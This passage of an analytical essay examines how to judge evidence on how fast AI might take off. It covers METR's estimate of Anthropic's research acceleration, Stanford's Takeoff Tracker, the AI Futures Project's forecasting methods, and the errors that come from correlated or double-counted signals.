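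It is also unclear how much faster AI improves when researchers get more done. Anthropic estimated that Mythos made its employees about four times as productive, and said that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a boost roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. In the AI Futures Project's model, the required speedup is around eightfold. Redwood Research doubts that the true productivity gain was anywhere near fourfold, but argues that if it were, takeoff would be much closer than most people think.

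### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

METR's November estimate avoids much of this problem because it is based on the models rather than on what employees say about themselves. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times.

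The main evidence is that scores for Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the increase in the growth rate to AI's help, though it is very uncertain about that number.

Anthropic had given lower figures. In September, it said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that the company's technical report on Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and Infobae says that its report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR explains that its own figure of 1.9 is higher than the one for Haiku because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. At least part of the rise over those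 few weeks therefore comes from using different data, so the three figures alone do not show that a takeoff is gathering pace.

Those unreleased models also help explain why followers don't seem to be falling further behind. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could reasonably argue that progress had hardly sped up.

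METR lists reasons to doubt its own result. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at research that requires judgement. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast by comparison. Employees also told METR that AI mostly assists people and seldom makes important contributions by itself, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

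Even so, this is the most relevant evidence about takeoff speed that outsiders have, because it is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Some well-informed observers had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

However, a twofold speed-up does not by itself imply a short takeoff. Suppose full automation of research requires six more years of progress at the old rate. If research stays twice as fast, it will take three years. If the speed-up itself doubles every year, from two to four to eight, it will take just over a year and a half. Because both cases start from the same measurement, forecasters would need METR to repeat the study to tell them apart, using the same index and including unreleased models each time.

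METR looked for obstacles that could stop the acceleration and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would impose significant limits over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and is not confident in this conclusion.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Anthropic gave METR access while preparing for its stock market listing, when dramatic figures could impress investors as well as governments. METR does not accept payment for its work, but it depends on laboratories for access to their models and data.

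A laboratory also has reasons to report low figures. Fast progress might frighten regulators or encourage competitors to spend more, and it can trigger a company's own safety commitments. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has read the policy and METR's report and thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If crossing it brings extra obligations, the company has an interest in estimates below two. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's own, which suggests that the company was not simply inflating its numbers.

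The public can't examine most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He argued that revealing the causes of the speedup would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

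If he means this, he must believe that at least some of the acceleration comes from methods that others could copy. But a company would also want to hide those methods if they had given it a single burst of progress that was about to end.

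## Why the signals mislead together, and how to combine them

Anthropic removed so much of METR's evidence that most people could judge the acceleration only by the reactions of better-informed people, many of whom were alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying the intelligence explosion seems to be coming in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or brings down the government. Cotra said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

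The three experts may not have become alarmed independently. Mother Jones describes METR's report as the most influential new evidence behind the change of mood. Cotra works at METR, and she and Christiano are married. If METR has misjudged Anthropic's progress, all three experts could be wrong for the same reason.

### One piece of news, many signals

If a laboratory releases an impressive model, its valuation may rise, investors may offer it more money, it may hire more staff, and forecasters may expect AGI sooner. Someone who treats these as four independent pieces of evidence is counting the same release four times.

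METR's report had a similar effect on forecasts. Five days after it came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gave the report as their biggest reason. A forecaster who has already taken account of METR's findings should therefore change their own forecast much less in response to this one.

The report also overlapped with what Anthropic had already published about its faster progress. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who were shocked by the report should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same thing. METR's confirmation still adds some evidence, because a company has reasons to slant its own figures, but it adds less than a new source would. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish has promised a further report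 with Anthropic's own analysis, which will presumably reuse much of the same data.

Outsiders also see only the investigations that companies allow. McCandlish said Anthropic began working with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. If companies invite investigators mainly when they expect acceleration, published investigations will overstate how often it occurs.

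### Signals that cause one another

Signals can also affect each other without any news about AI. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a laboratory, which spends it on computing power. The company that supplies the computing power builds a data centre and buys chips, and the chip maker's share price rises. A forecaster sees fundraising, compute orders, capital spending and share prices all increase because of the investors' decision. If investors see the rising share price and put another $10 billion into the laboratory, enthusiasm can grow without anyone learning more about the technology.

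This money can still speed up AI progress, because it buys chips even when investors provide it because of a mistaken belief. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. They note that the laboratories fund most of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations, rather than with current revenue.

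Forecasters should therefore count the spending once, as evidence of what investors believe, and separately estimate how much the extra chips will speed up AI. This speed-up matters less for a takeoff that lasts only months, because Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback loops that run through the wider economy to be slower than those within AI research.

### Figures that arrive after takeoff

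Many economic figures come out quarterly, and analysts often average them over a year to remove short-term fluctuations. Suppose economic growth jumps from 2% to 10% a year on 1 January, and a statistics office publishes each quarter's figure a month after the quarter ends. The one-year average would be 4% at the end of April, 6% at the end of July, 8% at the end of October and 10% only at the end of the following January, when a one-year takeoff would already be over. The delay would probably be longer, because output would take time to respond to better AI. This is another reason why ordinary growth figures are weak evidence against a short takeoff.

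Even METR's estimate has some delay built in. METR published it a week after finishing its investigation, but the main figure describes the average pace over about a year. If progress had continued at its old rate for nine months and then become four times as fast for three, the average would be

(9 × 1 + 3 × 4) ÷ 12 = 1.75

times the old rate. That is not far from the 1.9 METR reported, although by the end AI would be improving more than twice as fast as the average suggests. METR did not find such a pattern, but a yearly average would be slow to reveal one.

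### Evidence that can only point one way

Sceptics who count both hiring and job cuts against fast takeoff can catch their mistake with a simple check. Take the likelihood ratio for each possible outcome, multiply it by that outcome's probability if the hypothesis is false, and add the results. The total must be 1. In the invented hiring example from the first section, the ratio was 0.90 ÷ 0.98 for continued hiring and 0.10 ÷ 0.02 for a halt, so the sum is

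0.98 × (0.90 ÷ 0.98) + 0.02 × (0.10 ÷ 0.02) = 1

If both ratios were below 1, the total would be too.

The mistake becomes more serious when someone repeats it across several signals. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 20% probability of fast takeoff and finds a reason to multiply the odds by 0.8 after every observation, whatever it shows. After five observations, their probability is below 8%, a number they could have worked out before looking at any evidence.

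People who expect a fast takeoff can make the same mistake. They might take dramatic figures from Anthropic as proof that AI is accelerating, and missing figures as proof that the acceleration is too alarming to publish. They might see a product launch as a sign of rapid progress, and a cancelled launch as a sign of dangerous capabilities. Each interpretation is plausible by itself, but an outcome and its opposite can't both raise the probability of a fast takeoff.

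### The cost of counting evidence twice

Suppose, for illustration, that five signals are each twice as likely to occur if takeoff will be fast as if it will be slow. A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability of fast takeoff has odds of 0.25. If the signals are independent, the new odds are

0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

which is a probability of about 89%.

To see what happens if the signals share errors, think of each as an imperfect measurement of the same thing. The error in the average of n independent measurements has a variance of 1/n of the variance for one measurement, because some errors are too high, others are too low, and they partly cancel out. But if every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of the variance for one measurement. That is as large as it would be with only

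n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. With five signals and a correlation of 0.7, this comes to 5 ÷ 3.8, or about 1.3. The five signals together therefore multiply the odds by 2 to the power of 1.3, or about 2.5, instead of 32. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.62, and the probability is 38% instead of 89%.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent signals | Probability of fast takeoff |
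|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

The calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, that all the signals are equally informative and that every pair is equally correlated. Real signals won't fit these assumptions exactly. Nobody can measure ρ, because that would require data from many past takeoffs, so 0.7 is only an example. But even a correlation of 0.3 removes most of the apparent certainty.

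Good signals should move together, because they all respond to how fast AI is actually improving. The problem is correlated errors, which arise when the signals also all respond to something else, such as a surge in investor enthusiasm.

Adding more signals of the same kind hardly helps. With 100 more signals and a correlation of 0.7, the probability would rise only from 38% to 40%. Adding just one equally strong signal with unrelated errors would raise it to 55%. Forecasters should therefore spend less time collecting more examples of AI investors' optimism and more time looking for evidence that could be accurate even when those investors are wrong.

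### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

Forecasters can avoid interpreting each new figure to suit themselves by deciding in advance how they will judge it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a dashboard in June that tracks 12 economic indicators and rates each by a fixed procedure. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed six signs of an approaching "economic singularity", in which improving technology makes growth accelerate rapidly. According to *The Takeoff Tracker*, the Lab kept three of these signs, added others and promised monthly updates.

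The Lab left out two of Nordhaus' signs because they are hard to measure. It left out the third, a rising ratio of capital to output, because takeoff could push it either way. The ratio could rise while companies built equipment that had not yet raised output much, then fall as each machine produced far more. Leaving it out was sensible, because otherwise either a rise or a fall could be taken as evidence of takeoff.

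To rate an indicator, the Lab first fits a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how long departures from the trend typically last. It then simulates many paths the indicator might have taken after 2019 if it had fluctuated around its 2010 trend level, allowing for uncertainty in the estimated trend. The Lab compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated averages. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

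These were the ratings in June 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; ten-year real interest rates; capital's share across the supply chain for electronics, and for the industry where it is highest |

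(Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The supply-chain measures show how much of each dollar spent on a product eventually goes to owners of capital instead of workers. If this reached 100%, machines could make the product without any human labour.)

The Lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff, which seems right. If nothing unusual were happening and the simulations were accurate, each indicator would have a 20% chance of a mild or strong rating, so about 2.4 of the 12 would get one on average. Five actually got one. If the indicators were independent, five or more would get such a rating by chance about 7% of the time. But they are not independent, since three of the five concern the kinds of assets businesses own, and a boom in software investment could affect all three.

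The two strong ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Because the simulations hold the trend flat from 2010, an indicator that keeps rising at its old rate will eventually count as evidence of takeoff. Suppose an indicator was 40% in 2010 and has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since the 1990s. It would be 43.2% in 2026. If 95% of the simulated values were below 42%, the rating would be strong even though the trend had not changed. The Lab chose this method partly because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, and it describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical rise. But a trend that began long before modern AI is weak evidence about whether AI is now speeding up the economy.

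The Lab counts higher interest rates as evidence of takeoff, citing Chow and colleagues' argument, but Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell after AI releases that impressed forecasters. If their result is right, good news about AI could lower this indicator instead of raising it.

The tracker measures impact takeoff, so it would give little warning of a software-only takeoff.

### AI Futures Project's three methods

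Forecasters who want earlier warning have to use measures closer to AI research. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began combining three ways of predicting when an automated coder will arrive. Its original method extrapolated METR's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that AI can complete half the time. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite one would be enough.

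The group's preferred method now uses coding uplift, which is how many times as fast AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

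log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. If it is 4, as an internal survey at Anthropic suggested, the wait falls to about 13 months. If it is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, the wait rises to about 33 months. METR thought its range was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

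The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 with one model and 4 with another released about seven months later. Kokotajlo argues that the growth between them is informative even if employees exaggerate, as long as they don't exaggerate more than before. But the earlier figure is a median from a group chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so the two are a weak basis for a trend.

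The third method uses the leading AI developer's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extrapolate this relationship and guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. They accept that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates. The group combines them by taking a weighted average of their probability distributions. If each method gives a 50% chance by a certain date, the average does too, so agreement does not make the forecast more certain. This avoids the mistake in the five-signal example. But Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had agreed "independently", and became slightly more confident as a result.

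The three methods were not very independent. The same few people chose the inputs, and all three use the same model of how quickly AI capabilities will grow. Better coding models can also raise time horizons, uplift and revenue at once. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but might still have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. Lifland had seen the simpler uplift model's results before choosing his inputs.

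These methods are mainly about timelines. The August update also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now allows for the time it takes to train a new system after researchers improve the software. Neither the three measures nor the agreement between them produced that change.

### When the combined forecast failed

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with the most aggressive version of their model. If METR is right, three methods that agreed with each other all led the forecasters to underestimate the acceleration.

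They responded by trying more methods. Most of these predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which they define as when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, using only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
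| Extending the rise in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

Four of the five dates are in 2027, but the methods again share much of their evidence. They rely heavily on data from Anthropic, including METR's estimate, employees' opinions and the company's ratings of its own research. If Anthropic is unusual, or its best models happened to do especially well on benchmarks in 2026, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

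The earliest date has another weakness. The forecasters ran their old model with many different inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Few runs matched, so the ones they kept were unusual among all the runs. The true inputs may be unusual, but the model may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues discuss several possible faults but have not firmly concluded which is responsible.

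Requiring the model to also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made its predictions slower, because the runs that matched only the November figure typically had AI's contribution growing even faster than the two figures imply. If the May figure is accurate, it therefore helps to show how quickly the acceleration is growing.

Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He had also criticised forecasters for reacting too late. Both criticisms could be right, because people who ignored earlier evidence may give too much weight to the report that finally persuades them.

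### Measuring the feedback loop itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI improves AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more human researchers or training compute. Their basic calculation multiplies three quantities rather than extrapolating several trends.

The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, so 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. The second is how much AI's capabilities improve when algorithms become more efficient. On Epoch's index, 1% greater efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The third, which is the hardest to measure, is how much research productivity rises when AI's capabilities improve. They estimate from engineers' reports that each extra point raises it by about 9%.

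A 1% improvement in algorithms therefore leads, through the loop, to a further improvement of about

0.065 × 9% ≈ 0.59%

That leads to another improvement of about 0.34%, and so on. Each improvement is smaller than the last, so the process fades. It would sustain itself only if each point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%, since 0.065 × 15% is about 1%.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still have a large effect. In this example, all the improvements add up to about 2.4%, so feedback more than doubles the original gain. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop below the threshold, which is another reason it does not prove that an intelligence explosion has begun.

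But the estimate is also too uncertain to rule one out. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If research inputs were growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, however, the threshold would rise to about 22%. Such growth is plausible, because OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

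They also say that AI's contribution per point has been increasing recently. Lifland and colleagues extend a closely related trend to predict a superhuman AI researcher in July or December 2027. The two papers should not count as separate confirmations of that trend, because both use engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

Their model also shows how a temporary burst of progress could look like the start of a takeoff. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the computing power needed from 100 units to 55, so the same hardware can do 1.8 times as much training. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, the total would fall only to 50. Progress would be rapid at first and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

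AI might also improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including parts of AI research, but slowly at most other valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. Benchmarks and productivity inside laboratories could then rise much faster than revenue or economic growth. A forecaster who averaged all these signals would wrongly conclude that takeoff was moderately fast everywhere. It is better to keep measures of research, other capabilities and economic impact separate, and to treat a gap between them as evidence in itself.

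The paper also lists data that would help settle the question. Laboratories could publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. The spending shares would be useful as evidence of revealed preference. A laboratory that moved a large part of its research budget from human researchers to AI would probably believe that an extra dollar produced more research when spent on AI. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

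### Deciding in advance what would change one's mind

A forecaster who waits for the evidence before deciding what it means can easily fit it to an existing view. The online post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* avoids this by grading possible observations in advance. Its main question, like that of Cunningham and colleagues, is whether AI researchers who become more effective improve AI enough to keep the process going.

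The post classes these as strong evidence for a software-only takeoff:

- progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips approaches its limit
- a good randomised trial finds that extra research labour produces compounding gains
- laboratories or universities with little computing power continue to make major discoveries
- methods developed in small experiments also work on the largest models

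It rates the evidence as medium if a laboratory makes up for having less computing power with more talented staff. Large gains from automated coding and reports of rising productivity inside companies are only weak evidence, because good research also requires judgement about which experiments to run.

By these standards, Anthropic's employees feeling 12 times as productive should not have made people much more confident in a fast takeoff. METR's estimate deserves more weight, because it rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But another standard on the list is that evidence should separate research labour from the computing power used in experiments, and the public can't check how well METR did that.

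One commenter objects that even these observations might be uninformative, because a software-only takeoff may depend on AI gaining some ability that people have never been able to increase much, such as learning from very few experiments. Using earlier evidence would then be like studying the world in 2010 to predict how quickly COVID-19 would spread. The author replies that the first AIs to do research will probably work much like large numbers of human researchers, so weak returns now would make a takeoff less likely to start.

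This answer is reasonable for the start of takeoff, but it doesn't fully address the objection. If today's AI fails to start a takeoff, that shows only that its abilities are not enough, and a later system might still cross the threshold. Each failure should lower the probability of a software-only takeoff, but by less than if forecasters knew that AI's abilities would keep improving in the same way.

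In a comment on its April update, the AI Futures Project had also listed developments that might change its forecasts: a clearly accelerating trend in time horizons, good studies of coding uplift, and coding revenue on course to exceed the income of all software engineers. By August, it was using uplift and revenue in its model, but it had not said what result would make it expect slower progress, or how far any result should move its dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks laboratories to be more precise, including by predicting what should happen before powerful AI arrives, so that people can check the predictions along the way.

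A forecaster could do this for the next METR study. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a short takeoff and writes down these probabilities before METR repeats its investigation in a year's time:

| Speed-up that METR finds | Chance if takeoff will be short | Chance if takeoff will be long | New probability of a short takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 times | 10% | 35% | 7% |
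| 1.5 to 3 times | 30% | 50% | 13% |
| Over 3 times | 60% | 15% | 50% |

The forecaster gives these three outcomes overall chances of 30%, 46% and 24%. Weighted by those chances, the new probabilities average 20%, the same as the forecaster's starting probability. If the average were different, the forecaster would already expect to change their mind in a particular direction and should do so immediately. The table also shows that another doubling of the pace, which would probably make headlines, should slightly lower this forecaster's probability of a short takeoff.

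Such a table should give one ratio to each group of signals that share a source, like those that depend on investors' enthusiasm, instead of one to each signal. It should also include the date by which the evidence must arrive to be useful. If METR takes 11 weeks to investigate and a forecaster thinks takeoff might last six months, one study a year is not enough.

### The signals compared

The table below lists the signals from this and earlier sections. "Too low" means a signal tends to make AI's progress or effects look smaller or slower than they are, and "too high" means the opposite.

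| Signal | What it mainly measures | Lag | Likely error | Speed or arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Whether savers expect to be much richer, or dead | None, once investors change their minds | Too low if bond buyers don't share in AI's gains | Arrival |
| Bond yields around model releases | Changes in investors' expectations | Days to weeks | Unclear, because theories disagree about the direction | Arrival at most |
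| Share prices | Expected profits, risk and demand for insurance | None, once investors change their minds | Either | Arrival |
| Capital spending | Managers' expectations and fear of rivals | Quarterly reports, though plans look ahead | Too high | Arrival |
| Laboratories' compute orders | Demand that managers can safely plan for | Orders come one to two years before use | Too low | Arrival |
| Laboratories' revenue | Use, prices and market share | Weeks after each quarter | Too low for capabilities; too high for adoption if one laboratory is winning customers | Arrival; speed of impact if growth stays extreme |
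| Fundraising and listings | Need for money and investors' enthusiasm | Months | Either | Little on either |
| Contracts on AGI announcements | What a company will say, and when | Minutes in theory, but few people trade | Either | Arrival |
| Metaculus question on months between milestones | Forecasters' opinions about takeoff | Months, because old forecasts remain | Either | Speed |
| Bets by insiders | Decisions a company has already made | Hours or days before the event | Innocent bets can look suspicious | Little on either |
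| Advertising and side products | Need for revenue, and hedging | Months | Too low | Little on either |
| Hiring | Work that still needs people | Months | Too low | Arrival; speed if research staff shrink while research accelerates |
| Paused training and withheld models | Danger, outside pressure or value for research | Days to months | Either | Speed only if a laboratory keeps a safe model for research |
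| Gap between leading and following models | Whether one laboratory is pulling away | Months | Too low, because of copying and unreleased models | Speed |
| Price of a fixed task | Algorithms, chips and profit margins | Weeks | Too high if chips or margins explain the fall | Weakly, speed |
| Employees' share sales | Confidence in the company, and caution | Months between sales | Too low | Little on either |
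| Resignations and open letters | Sincerity and fear of danger | Days | Too high, because alarming departures attract attention | Little on either |
| Employees' productivity estimates | How much AI seems to help individuals | Weeks | Too high | Weakly, speed |
| Laboratories' automation figures | How much research AI does | Weeks to months | Too high when many tasks cross a boundary together | Weakly, speed |
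| METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | How fast benchmark scores are rising | A week to publish, but averages about a year | Too high if gains are narrow; too low if the pace is still rising | Speed |
| Stanford's Takeoff Tracker | Changes in the US economy | Months, plus a one-year average | Too low in a short takeoff; too high where old trends continue | Speed of impact |
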